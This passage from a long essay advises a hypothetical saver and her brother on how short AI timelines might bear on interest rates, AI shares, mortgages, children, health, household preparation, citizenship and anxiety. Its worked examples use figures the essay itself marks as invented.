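| 20% (ordinary future only) | 7.4% |

Actual rates are much lower than her forecast implies, though they have risen. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% in May 2023, according to *Transformative AI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). It was 2.75% in March 2026, according to Basil Halperin in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By August it was around 3%, close to an 18-year high, according to Robertson's *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). If AI explained all of the real rate above 2%, investors would be assigning roughly a one-in-four chance that money stops mattering within thirty years.

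AI probably explains only part of why long-term yields are high, and that part may have little to do with AGI. Robertson's sources point to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, decent growth, and central banks that no longer buy bonds. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields didn't fall when AI shares dropped in early November. That week's market moves are weak evidence about AGI, since investors could worry about data centre permits in 2027 without changing their expectations for AI in 2045.

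Several economists have looked for a more direct link by checking what bond yields do when AI companies release new models. The results don't agree:

- Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, found that US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major releases in 2023 and 2024. On their model, each release made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of either extinction or extreme abundance.
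- Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero.
- Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the long-run real rate, which has risen by about one point since 2020. Their estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

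These studies cover a few dozen releases at most, and other news came out in the same weeks. They provide no evidence that investors have steadily raised their expectations of transformative AI with each new model.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they wrote that interest rates are low either because transformative AI is further away than many people think or because markets are badly wrong. Halperin still leans towards trusting markets. He thinks investors are ruling out explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps twenty, though he says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect growth of 5%.

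Low rates also fit a future in which AGI leaves most savers worse off. Suppose money matters three times as much to savers in the "abundance held by a few" future as in an ordinary one, because they have lost their wages. With the 30-year-old's probabilities, the bond in the table would then pay only about 2.2%, almost the same as if nobody expected AGI. The true effect is probably smaller, because the wealthy investors who own most bonds would be hurt less by losing a salary. Still, rates of 3% are better evidence against imminent extinction or riches for everyone than against AGI itself.

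This gives someone with short timelines some reason to think markets underrate AGI, but the market is also a reason for her to doubt her own forecast. Thousands of professional investors can read the same forecasts she has read, and they lose money if they ignore good ones.

### Why AI shares could disappoint even if AGI comes soon

Even if she is right about AGI and the market is wrong, AI shares might not be a good way to profit. Chow and colleagues point out that governments might take over a company that built transformative AI, that some AI companies have promised to cap their profits or might give away large profits, and that the winner might be a private company whose shares she can't buy.

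The profits could also go to someone else. Manidis and Roberts (*The Commanding Heights*, 2026) point out that Gutenberg went insolvent, and that the people who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. They argue that new AI models become commodities within months, so lasting wealth will go to whoever controls the scarce things AI needs to be useful. If so, someone who correctly picks the company that builds AGI might do worse than someone who owns power stations.

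Higher interest rates are another problem. Faster growth raises a company's future profits, but those profits are worth less today if investors can earn more elsewhere. If payouts grow at the same rate as the economy, the share price is 1/(*r* − *g*) times the yearly payout, where *r* is the interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. With log utility, the two effects cancel out. But if *σ* is 0.5, so that people are less willing to move spending between years, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% cuts the price from 50 times the payout to about 3 times. The share price of a company that grows much faster than the economy might not fall, but an average company's would.

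These problems can eliminate her advantage over the market. Suppose she puts the chance of fast automation at 40%, twice what the $100 price implies, but thinks the share would triple in only half of those cases and lose half its value in the others. Her chance of tripling her money is then 20%, the same as the price implies.

If AGI comes in 2040, the price of an AI share in 2031 will still depend mostly on ordinary things such as sales, interest rates and investors' enthusiasm, and a saver has to be able to hold the share through those changes. She also has to consider what happens to the share without AGI. One saver in 2021 left this out when he chose three technology companies by counting their research papers, just because AGI would be good for them. If a share has a 25% chance of tripling and a 75% chance of halving, a saver would gain 12.5% on average but would most likely lose half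 her money.

The investors in Habryka, Eden and colleagues' *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (2023) disagree about how heavily to bet on AI. Will Eden, a biotech investor, recommends a broad index fund, which owns a little of almost every large company and so will own most of the winners. Oliver Habryka objects that this defers completely to the market. He thinks AI will matter much more than market prices imply, and would put 20–40% of his money into a more concentrated bet. Mowshowitz, a former trader, takes a middle position, holding somewhat more in AI than the market does without worrying about the exact mix.

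A small extra holding seems about right for someone who only wants to bet against the market. A large one makes sense only if she is right about AGI, who will profit from it, and when other investors will notice.

### Insuring a programmer's wages

Buying AI shares as insurance can make sense even if the market prices them correctly. In an invented example, a programmer with $100,000 in savings puts 30% of it into AI shares like the one above, which triple in value under fast automation and halve otherwise. The other $70,000 keeps its value in both cases.

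| | Fast automation | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Other savings | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| AI shares bought for $30,000 | $90,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $160,000 | $85,000 |

He gains $60,000 if automation is fast and loses $15,000 if it isn't. Let *p* be the chance of fast automation. If he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average dollar outcome, he breaks even when *p* × 60,000 = (1 − *p*) × 15,000, so *p* = 20%.

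But he isn't equally well off in the two cases. Suppose he will earn another $400,000 over the next several years if fast automation doesn't happen, and nothing if it does. The shares then raise his total resources from $100,000 to $160,000 when he has no wages, and lower them from $500,000 to $485,000 when he does. Under log utility, he breaks even when

*p* × ln(160/100) = (1 − *p*) × ln(500/485)

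which gives a *p* of about 6%. A retired person with the same savings, the same log utility and no wages to lose would need a 26% chance. The gap between 6% and 26% comes entirely from the programmer's job, since both of them face the same shares at the same price.

If he thinks the chance is 10%, he expects to lose $7,500 on average by buying them, but he should still buy them and treat that loss as an insurance premium. He should not think of them as a bargain, because someone with the same forecast who only wanted to make a profit would not buy them.

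The shares work as insurance only to the extent that they rise when his wages disappear. If they triple in only half of the futures with fast automation and lose half their value in the rest, his break-even chance rises from 6% to about 17%. Any reason why AI might fail to enrich shareholders is therefore also a reason against buying the shares as insurance. The insurance will also leave most of his potential loss uncovered, since $60,000 is much less than $400,000.

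Other worried workers may already have pushed up the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear a sudden advance in AI that would enlarge the economy by half but cut their own spending by a quarter. They can't buy the private companies that would gain the most, so they buy listed AI shares as partial insurance. Even with only a 1% chance of such an advance in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. The doubling depends on how strongly the investors dislike risk. AI agents wrote the paper to a specification by Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, who acknowledges mistakes in some of it. Still, when many people want the same insurance, each of them should expect a lower return from it, and a high price doesn't prove that the market is confident about AGI.

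Holding AI shares as insurance against lost wages suits some people much better than others. The 30-year-old's brother, who is about to look for programming work, has more to insure than a nurse or a retired teacher. Someone who works for an AI company and owns a lot of its shares may already have too many. The brother would also need to keep the shares somewhere he can sell them when his wages stop, which rules out a locked pension.

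### When AI shares fell in late 2026

Recent events show how badly this can go. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Chip stocks fell further, with an index of them losing a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). In early December the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest Nasdaq companies, fell 2.63% in one day (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

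If the programmer had put his $30,000 into chip shares at the end of September, he would have had about $22,500 two months later, a loss he could live with. If he had borrowed $100,000 and put it into chip shares along with his own $100,000, his own money would have shrunk to about $50,000 before interest, and his broker might have forced him to sell before then. Eden warns that such loans also become very expensive if interest rates jump, and Chow and colleagues expect rates to jump as AGI approaches.

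AI didn't get worse in those two months, and the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines five days after the November fall. Investors were worried about other things, including whether new rules would slow data centre construction. So someone can lose a lot of money on AI shares even as their AGI forecast looks more accurate each week.

A technology worker faces the worse danger of losing his job just as his shares fall. If investors stop funding AI projects, companies may lay off the programmers who build them, and the shares will already be down when he needs to sell. With a 20% chance of an AI bust in which he earns nothing for those years and his shares halve, his break-even chance of fast automation would rise from 6% to about 11%. It would rise less if the bust cost him only some of his wages.

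So AI shares insure him against AI that works too well, but make things worse if AI disappoints investors. He should consider both effects before he buys, particularly if his employer also pays him in shares. Selling his employer's shares as soon as he is allowed to, and spreading the money more widely, would reduce the danger from disappointed investors at little cost.

### Borrowing, property and cash

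If real interest rates are going to rise a lot, the simplest way to profit is to take out a long-term, fixed-rate loan now. Todd mentions this as one way to prepare for AGI, and Mowshowitz describes his own fixed-rate mortgage as a good deal that AI made better.

Suppose someone borrows $300,000 for thirty years at a fixed 6.5%, with payments of about $1,900 a month. If interest rates jumped to 15%, about $150,000 invested at the new rate would cover the remaining payments, so the debt would have lost half its value. If rates fell instead, many US borrowers could refinance at the lower rate. Unlike a broker who lends money for investing, a mortgage lender generally can't demand early repayment when markets fall.

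This is mainly a bet against the market, and a more expensive one than it was a few years ago. Fixed mortgage rates in the United States tend to follow the yield on ten-year government bonds, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026) put at 4.85% in late November. Borrowing is also poor insurance against losing a job, because the borrower still owes $1,900 a month after her wages stop, and a debt that has halved in value on paper doesn't help if she loses the home. She should borrow only what she could keep repaying through a year or two without work.

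The home itself is harder to judge. Chow and colleagues think land could become far more valuable if AI can replace workers but can't make more land, though higher interest rates would push its price down. Noah Kreutter, another investor in the 2023 discussion, prefers places where homes are cheap and would avoid cities such as New York, where well-paid office workers keep prices high. If a programmer buys a flat near a cluster of technology companies, his job, shares and home could all lose value for the same reason.

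Owning a home protects people against rising rents, whatever happens to its price. That matters for the 30-year-old, who worries about affording rent at 70. But a home is slow and costly to sell, and Mowshowitz advises treating that as a bigger drawback than usual when the world may change quickly. Buying is reasonable if she would want to live in the same place for ten years even without AGI, but not if her only reason is that she expects AI to make land scarce.

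Cash is the most useful choice in a bust. Eden recommends keeping it in money-market funds or short-term government bonds, because these start paying more soon after rates rise. If rates rise by one percentage point, a long-term bond that pays out only in thirty years loses about a quarter of its value, while one that pays out in three months loses about a quarter of one percent. The programmer might keep a year's spending in cash from the $70,000 he didn't put into AI shares before investing the rest.

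Money for an ordinary future can also go into something safer than shares. Lange reports that ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds now pay 2.95% a year above inflation. If the 30-year-old bought $10,000 of them and held them for the full ten years, reinvesting the interest at the same rate, she would have about $13,400 in today's money before tax. If she sold early, she might get back less than she paid. The Chinese finance site JRJ reported that a global index of inflation-linked bonds fell 1.91% in November, while AI shares were falling.

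### Does buying AI shares fund AI developers?

Some people who fear AI don't want to own shares in the companies building it. They argue that buying shares pushes up the price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money and so speeds up work they think could kill everyone.

The usual reply is that someone who buys a listed share pays its previous owner, not the company. Mowshowitz adds that companies such as Microsoft and Google have so much money that a small investor can't change what they spend on AI. He sees a stronger objection to investing directly in private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do receive the money.

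The reply isn't quite complete, because large technology companies pay many of their employees in new shares, and a higher share price makes those employees cheaper to hire. Another participant in the discussion estimates that the new shares amount to several percent of some companies each year. Suppose that the programmer's $30,000 permanently raises a company's market value by $30,000, and that the company gives staff new shares worth 3% of its value each year. Those shares would then be worth about $900 more each year. That is tiny for a company that spends many billions, though he could reasonably decide to give at least that much to AI safety.

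These companies also need outside money more than they did in 2023. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in the whole of 2025. Someone who buys a newly issued bond lends money directly to the company. So a saver who avoids AI shares for ethical reasons but puts the money into a corporate bond fund may do more to pay for data centres than if she had bought the shares.

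Owning the shares might also affect her judgement. Habryka has tried to persuade friends at AI companies to get rid of their shares, because he thinks people find it hard to think clearly about slowing AI down when a slowdown would cost them a lot of money. Mowshowitz isn't worried about his own judgement, since his holdings are a small hedge against much larger potential losses. For most savers, a few thousand dollars in AI shares probably won't change what they believe. Someone who advises a government on AI, or whose savings are mostly in one AI company, has much better reason to sell.

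## Children, health, home and daily life

The 30-year-old can move her savings next month if her forecast changes, but she can't undo having a child or get back the years in which she could have had one. She and her partner had planned to start trying for a baby in about two years. Some of her friends say AGI is a reason to wait, and others think it would be wrong to have a child at all.

### Whether it is fair to the child

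Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, answers the second group in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (Wise, 2024). *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025) credits her essay with articulating a new kind of parenting anxiety. Wise thinks it is better to have a reasonably happy life that ends early than never to be born. Most children seem to her to enjoy life by about the age of one, so she thinks even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth it for her own children. When she asked the older ones, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Mowshowitz agrees, saying he would much rather exist for a while than not at all.

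The children's answers are weak evidence, since few children would tell their mother anything else. The argument depends on comparing a short, good life with no life. Many people believe that a happy life that never begins is no loss to anyone. They can accept that a short life would be good for the child without seeing that as a reason to have a child. For them, Wise answers the objection that having a child would be unfair, but the reason to have one has to come from the parents' own wish.

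Wise assumes the worst case is death, not a dystopia in which people live on and suffer. She admits she hasn't properly thought through the possibility of dystopia, and says anyone undecided about having children should think about it more. People who expect such a dystopia have a much stronger objection to having children than people who expect either extinction or a normal life. A future in which a few people hold the wealth is a weaker objection, because a child could grow up poor and still be glad to be alive.

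People with the altruistic aim also worry about the time children take from their work. Wise thinks they can reasonably put either their family or their work first, but she doesn't believe the theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. Mowshowitz is more optimistic, because he thinks people can do only so much creative work in a day, and that children teach their parents things that help them think about AI. He would consider different advice only for the very few people who are uniquely placed to help. Wise's view seems more realistic for the first few years of parenthood. She also thinks it would be corrosive if people in a field came to see childlessness as a sign of dedication.

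### Waiting for better fertility medicine

In *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin advises people not to rush into having children. He expects fertility medicine to advance so much in the 2030s that having a baby in one's forties will be about as routine as having one in one's thirties is today. He says women who think they have less time often settle for the wrong partner.

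With today's medicine, a woman's chance of conceiving falls during her thirties, and faster towards forty. IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, gets around many fertility problems but doesn't make her eggs any younger.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the 30-year-old has a 90% chance of having a child if she starts trying at 32, and a 50% chance if she starts at 40 with today's medicine. Suppose also that the treatments Levin expects would raise the second figure to 90%. Her timeline gives a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, when she will be 40. If usable treatments follow by then in half of those futures, waiting until 40 gives her a chance of

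0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 50% = 64%

so the delay costs her 26 percentage points. Levin would put the cost lower. In the comments on his post, he gives AGI a more than 80% chance of arriving before 2037. At 80%, and if the treatments always came in time, waiting would cost her only 8 points.

Most of that gap comes from how quickly AGI leads to a treatment clinics can offer, not from when AGI arrives. Fertility medicine could be slower than most, because regulators would probably want to see how the first children turned out before letting many clinics use a new way of making eggs. The 30-year-old should replace the invented percentages with published success rates by age from clinics and health authorities, and ask a doctor about her own case.

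Waiting two years at 30 only slightly lowers a woman's chance of having a child, and she might learn a lot about AI and her job in that time. At 38, the same wait could take away much of her remaining chance. Levin is right that a bad choice of partner is also hard to undo. A woman who hasn't met the right partner could freeze some eggs, which stops them aging. Egg freezing is expensive and doesn't guarantee a baby, but it doesn't depend on AGI.

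Wise's essay tells of a friend's parents who asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war. He said yes. A reader replied that if priests had been saying no, couples might have had their babies in the 1990s instead. Waiting would have worked for a couple in their twenties, but probably not for one close to forty.

The chance of catastrophe can be a reason to have children early or to wait, depending on why someone wants them. Someone who mostly wants to raise young children will have more years with them before any catastrophe if she starts early, while someone who mostly looks forward to adult children and grandchildren has more reason to wait and see whether there will be time for that. A couple who expect to lose their wages soon may also want to build up some savings first.

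*When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* (Norman, 2026) recommends Levin's list, but Norman disagrees with this item more than any other. He thinks having children is probably good despite the risk, though he wants to think more before having any. Keeping to the original plan looks best for the 30-year-old. A ten-year delay would be a large bet on one kind of medical progress, and she couldn't get the years back if that progress didn't come.

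### Bringing up children

Wise feels that parents who prepare their children for college and a career may be like parents in 1750 who trained their children as blacksmiths, just before the factories came. But stopping in 1750 would have been far too early. Wise's children go to ordinary schools, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She makes smaller changes, such as more hugs and more travel, even when it means missing school.

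Parents differ on how much children should use AI. In 2024 Wise kept her children away from chatbots because she worried that they might become too attached to one. Another parent replied that their eight-year-old son loved using ChatGPT as a maths and English tutor. The two approaches are largely compatible, since a child can use AI as a tutor without having an AI companion.

Neither Wise nor Mowshowitz thinks parents should dwell on the danger. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide it from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war, but he thinks telling them they may not grow up would only distress them. One of Wise's daughters became interested in extinction when she learned about the dinosaurs, and used to look out the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI since then, but the children worry more about pandas losing their habitat.

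### Health when lives might get much longer

A 35-year-old who rides a motorcycle risks about 45 years of expected life. Levin argues that the figure is several times higher if AGI leads to medicine that lets people live far longer.

The 30-year-old can check this with her own probabilities and some invented lifespans:

| Future | Chance | Years she would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 25% | 10 |
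| Ordinary, or abundance held by a few | 45% | 50 |
| Shared abundance, with much longer lives | 30% | 200 |
| Average | | 85 |

Without AI, she would expect to live about 50 more years, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed would shorten her life by 18 days on average. With the figures in the table, the same risk shortens it by 31 days. If she values the later years of a very long life less, and so counts the 200 years as 100, her average is still 55 years.

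Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2022, one person had stopped caring about the risk of dying from Covid or in a car crash, because short timelines made them value the rest of their life less. With the lifespans in the table, and the same ratio between the other two rows, that makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 60%.

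Levin says accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44. People that age can reduce their risk a good deal by not driving when drunk, tired or distracted, avoiding hard drugs and binge drinking, and looking after their mental health.

Slow damage is a little different, because future doctors might be able to repair it. Levin thinks smoking is probably less deadly for young people than current statistics suggest, but he still advises against it because it also does harm sooner. The person who had stopped worrying about cars also decided against a mouth guard for tooth grinding, since the worst damage was years away. That decision spares them some discomfort if AI kills everyone first or dentists learn to regrow enamel, but otherwise it leaves them with bad teeth. Another reader then described a device that only has to be worn once every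 week or two after the first week, so the person may not have had to choose between discomfort and tooth damage.

Neglecting a condition that could kill her benefits the 30-year-old only in a catastrophe, and even then it saves her only a little effort. If she ignores high blood pressure and the future is ordinary, she may have a stroke at 58. If medicine later improves dramatically, she has to survive long enough to benefit. The person with the mouth guard problem had also tried caring less about food, but gave that up because eating badly made them feel worse straight away.

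Levin also suggests that when doctors say a patient will "never" recover, the patient should take it to mean not for 5 to 20 years. He predicts that most paralysed people who are middle-aged or younger will walk again. This isn't certain, but the possibility should affect some choices. If a better cure may be coming, a patient has more reason to choose a safe treatment that keeps her stable over a dangerous operation that might cure her. But the prospect of a better cure is no reason to put off a treatment that already works.

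### Preparing a household

Norman wrote his guide after someone asked how to prepare for AI going badly wrong. He recommends preparations that are cheap and useful in many situations, and that don't depend on predicting exactly what will happen. He would spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on them, and then go back to helping prevent disasters.

His list has three parts:

- **A reusable respirator.** A mask with suitable filters costs roughly £20–£40 and could be impossible to buy once a severe pandemic starts. It works only if it fits, so each member of the household may need a different size, and everyone should practise checking the seal. A beard can stop it from sealing.
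- **Better computer security.** This means a password manager with a different password for every account, two-factor authentication, automatic updates and backups. Families should also agree never to send money in response to an urgent message until they have checked it another way, because AI makes it easier to imitate a relative.
- **Supplies for one or two weeks.** These include food, water, medicine and batteries. People with plenty of space and money might keep enough for a month or two, though he is less sure that the extra is worthwhile.

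Levin also recommends copying family photographs and unfinished novels to an offline drive, in case a cyberattack destroys what is stored online.

These preparations can make sense even if the odds of needing them are low. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 30-year-old spends £300, values her week at £700, and would avoid harm worth £20,000 to her if she needed the preparations. They are worthwhile if she thinks the chance of needing them is above 5%. Floods, power cuts and fraud also happen in normal worlds, so Norman's claim that there isn't much point in preparing for a world that carries on as normal seems too strong.

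A second week and another £1,000 would probably help her much less. The first bottles of water matter more than the fortieth, and the family only needs to agree once on its rule about urgent messages.

Norman doesn't think even a luxury bunker would save its owner from a misaligned AI that set out to kill everyone. He also sees little that anyone can do to prepare for a world that is deeply and permanently worse. Household supplies help people get through a few bad weeks while others work to restore normal life, for example after an attack on the power grid, a period of rioting, or a rogue AI that people eventually contain.

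### Citizenship and where to live

Todd recommends saving in case wages collapse, and thinks people should also consider which government would support them afterwards. If AGI makes a few countries very rich, they may share the money mostly with their own citizens. He suggests getting citizenship of a country likely to control that wealth, such as the United States or a close ally, and completing any immigration before AI progress speeds up. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he also discussed citizenship and how governments might redistribute the gains.

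Applying for another citizenship is probably sensible for someone who already qualifies through marriage, ancestry or long residence. The application involves some fees and paperwork and can take years, but the citizenship is useful for ordinary reasons such as work and family. It makes sense to check first whether the applicant would lose their current citizenship and what taxes they would owe. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens even when they live abroad.

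Moving to another country only for this reason is much riskier. She benefits if AGI produces enormous wealth, her new country gets a large share, the government distributes it, and new citizens are included. If she gives each condition a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 13%. She may also have left her parents, her friends and a good job. The odds are better for someone whose own government could barely afford to support people without work, because even a modest welfare state would be a large improvement.

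Todd also recommends having a safe place outside the cities and a supportive community. A house in the country could be much safer than a city flat during a war or serious unrest. But it might be further from a hospital, and it could make it harder to follow his advice to get to know people who are well informed about AI, many of whom live in a few large cities.

Most people can get much of the benefit without moving. The 30-year-old could ask a cousin in the country whether she and her partner could stay for a few weeks in an emergency, and offer the cousin a place to stay in the city in return. This arrangement meets Norman's standard because it is cheap and useful whatever happens. Selling her flat and changing jobs would not meet that standard.

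### What an emergency should change

Several people told Anna Salamon, who co-founded a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Salamon, 2022), she gives two tests for when that makes sense.

The first is how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may be right for someone with a problem to solve in the next five hours, but not for someone whose problem will take a year. The same applies to skipping exercise, running up debts and calling in favours, although some of these can go on longer than others before they cause trouble.

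Suppose the brother gets a job in AI safety and works 70 hours a week instead of 45 for a year. If every hour is as productive as before, he does nearly 19 months' worth of normal work in 12. If he then burns out and is too ill to work for eight months, that work has taken him 20 months. The sprint helps if everything important happens in that first year. Otherwise, he has done less than he would have at a normal pace.

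The second test is whether anyone knows how to solve the problem. A family that will lose its home unless it pays the mortgage knows that long hours at a dull job will bring in the money. Salamon didn't think anyone knew that clearly what would help with AI. When people don't know what will help, she thinks they should protect abilities that are useful in many situations, such as learning new things, working well in groups and noticing when they are wrong. People acquire many of these abilities through friendships, hobbies and reading that look like a distraction.

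Salamon wouldn't have been too surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Forecast timelines have shortened since then, so her first test now favors working hard more than it did. But her conclusion depended more on how little people knew about which work would help than on the timing. A researcher who knows which experiment needs to be finished before a model's release has a good reason to work late that month. Salamon saw people exhausting themselves in machine-learning internships chosen more or less at random, and short timelines don't justify that.

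An emergency can also wake people up to what matters to them. Salamon had heard that people who come close to death sometimes drop habits and obligations that never mattered to them. She suggests looking at whether a person's new habits build their long-term abilities or use them up. Someone who starts exercising, makes friends and tries new things has probably woken up. Someone who lives on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in, and says there is no time to read, is using up abilities they may need later. One reader noticed that emergencies appealed to them because there seemed to be only one possible move, which spared them the discomfort of choosing.

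Salamon firmly opposes giving up on love or children because of AI, though she says this is probably her hardest opinion to justify. She worries, partly from her own experience, that people who set aside their deepest personal goals lose touch with what they care about in general.

### Keeping ordinary routines

In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, describes a fast world, in which AI will transform everything within a few years, and a slow one, in which there is always next weekend. She thinks people trying to reduce the risks from AI should work in the fast world but not live there. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward with them to decades of marriage, because that is part of being happy for them. She also worries about coming to pity teenagers on their way to school, as if their efforts were pointless.

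People can keep most of this without deceiving themselves, though Sarah calls it compartmentalisation, and even a form of denial. The 30-year-old thinks she has a 20% chance of an ordinary life at 60, and a much higher chance of one over the next few years. She can honestly look forward to a friend's marriage while knowing that, like any marriage, it might not last as long as they all hope.

Wise and Sarah both cite C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be "doing sensible and human things" when it arrived, such as working, bathing the children and playing tennis. A reader of Wise's essay wondered whether survivors of the atomic bombs would find this badly oversimplified. Lewis's advice suits people who can't affect the danger better than those who can, and Wise says it doesn't give enough weight to trying hard to prevent the disaster.

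Levin suggests spending more time with grandparents and other old people, because most people now in their eighties and nineties won't live long enough to benefit from any breakthrough in medicine. A healthy 30-year-old, by contrast, may be able to hike in the Andes later. Seeing more of old people is good advice whether AGI goes well, goes badly or never comes.

### What short timelines have done to people

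The people who answered the LessWrong question reported very different effects. One asked out their crushes, which went well. Another got back together with a partner of about ten years, learned to build the software they had always wanted to write, and gave more to charity. Someone who had lived miserably to retire early began spending more and took up writing short stories before AI could do it better. One person was reconsidering having children and expected to spend the time and money on children already in their life instead.

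Others found it harder. The person who skipped the mouth guard felt about 30% more anxious and kept an ordinary job partly because it was steadying. A very reclusive person who feared dying before 40 wanted to leave their parents' house but hadn't. After another reader reminded them, they reported staying on a friend's organic farm and feeling physically and emotionally healthier.

The respondents were a few dozen volunteers from one website, so their answers can't show how common any of this is, and people who were doing very badly may not have replied. But most of the changes that respondents were pleased with, such as asking someone out, would have been good ideas whatever the forecast. The changes that depended on the world ending soon, such as neglecting their health, could hurt them later.

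### Anxiety, and getting help

Many people who have never heard of AI timelines are anxious about AI. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), a survey of 1,690 American adults, 61% agreed that they felt anxious about AI's rise and 48% that they were excited. Only 21% strongly agreed that they were anxious. Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, gives a figure of one in four in its *Survey* (2026). Estimates of how many people are anxious therefore depend a lot on how strong the feeling must be to count.

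Hajek, Zwar and colleagues surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025 for *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (2025). The average anxiety score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, somewhat below the midpoint of 84, but scores varied widely. Women, older people and those with less education scored higher on average.

The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events, Personal Finances* (2026) reports that anxiety about emerging technology rose over the past year, but current events and paying bills were the leading sources of anxiety, at 62% each. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) cites Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI with clients, including some who don't work in technology.

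None of these surveys shows that AI is making people ill. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatrist's review of the research, concludes that AI anxiety is best understood as a reaction to stress, not a separate disorder. AI anxiety can make existing problems worse. In a study of 217 Romanian adults, people with more stress from AI-related technology also had more symptoms of anxiety, but the stress accounted for only about 12% of the differences in their symptoms. The study measured everyone once, so it can't show whether the stress or the symptoms came first.

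Jo distinguishes several kinds of AI anxiety, including fear of losing a job and fear for humanity's survival. People who cope badly with uncertainty may find the second kind especially hard, because the threat is large, vague and mostly out of their control. A clinician has to work out whether a fear is proportionate to a real risk and how it affects the patient's life. Warning signs include poor sleep, withdrawing from other people, struggling at work, and suicidal thoughts. Anyone having suicidal thoughts needs help straight away, from a crisis line, a doctor or the emergency services, whatever they believe about AI. Those thoughts are a sign of treatable distress, and they often pass.

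Established treatments for anxiety and depression are a reasonable place to start, although Jo found few studies that tested them on AI anxiety. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to examine frightening thoughts and look for more balanced ones. A patient who is sure AI will take her job might come to think that it will take over some tasks but that her judgement will still be needed. That may not persuade someone who has studied the forecasts and expects to lose her job. Acceptance and commitment therapy may suit her better, because it doesn't require her to change her forecast. She learns to notice the thought without organising her day around it, and to spend her time on the people and activities she values.

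One person in the effective altruism community, whose timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months, compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis that came with uncertainty and isolation. They went to counselling and found that antidepressants helped. They also started throwing more parties for loved ones and kept saving for retirement.

In Verasight's *Americans are anxious but few seek therapy* (2026), only 22% of adults had seen a mental health professional for counselling or therapy in the past year. Psychiatric News' *APA’s Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events, Finances* (2026) reports that one in three would be willing to talk to a chatbot instead if they were struggling. Jo accepts that chatbots can offer some temporary comfort, but warns that vulnerable people may use them in place of friends, family and treatment, and become more isolated.

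Reading less news about AI may also help. Jo suggests choosing a few reliable sources, setting a time limit, and not looking anything up before bed, because people who search for reassurance often find something worse. The 30-year-old would lose very little by doing this, since she reviews her pension once a year and anything she reads late at night is unlikely to change what she should do the next day.

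## Deciding how far to trust other people's forecasts and advice

To estimate her timeline, the 30-year-old read several forecasters, talked to friends who had read the same ones, and settled on numbers somewhere in between. Her brother has now been told by a friend who works in AI safety to forget the doctorate and apply for jobs because, she says, AGI will be here by 2029. The friend knows far more about AI than he does, so he is tempted to follow her advice.

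That would be deference, which means adopting a conclusion because another person holds it, rather than because of their reasons. People defer about most things, from train times to the dose of a painkiller, and they would get little done otherwise. But he has better reason to defer on some parts of the friend's advice than on others.

### Facts, values and fit

The friend is making a factual claim (AGI will arrive by 2029), a value judgement (AI safety should come before other things he could do in his twenties) and a judgement about fit (he would do well in one of these jobs now).

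Deferring to others makes the most sense on questions of fact, such as when AGI will arrive. The year will be the same for everyone, so a good forecast is as useful to the person relying on it as to the forecaster. People who have spent years on the question have seen evidence that others haven't, and events will eventually show how accurate their forecasts were.

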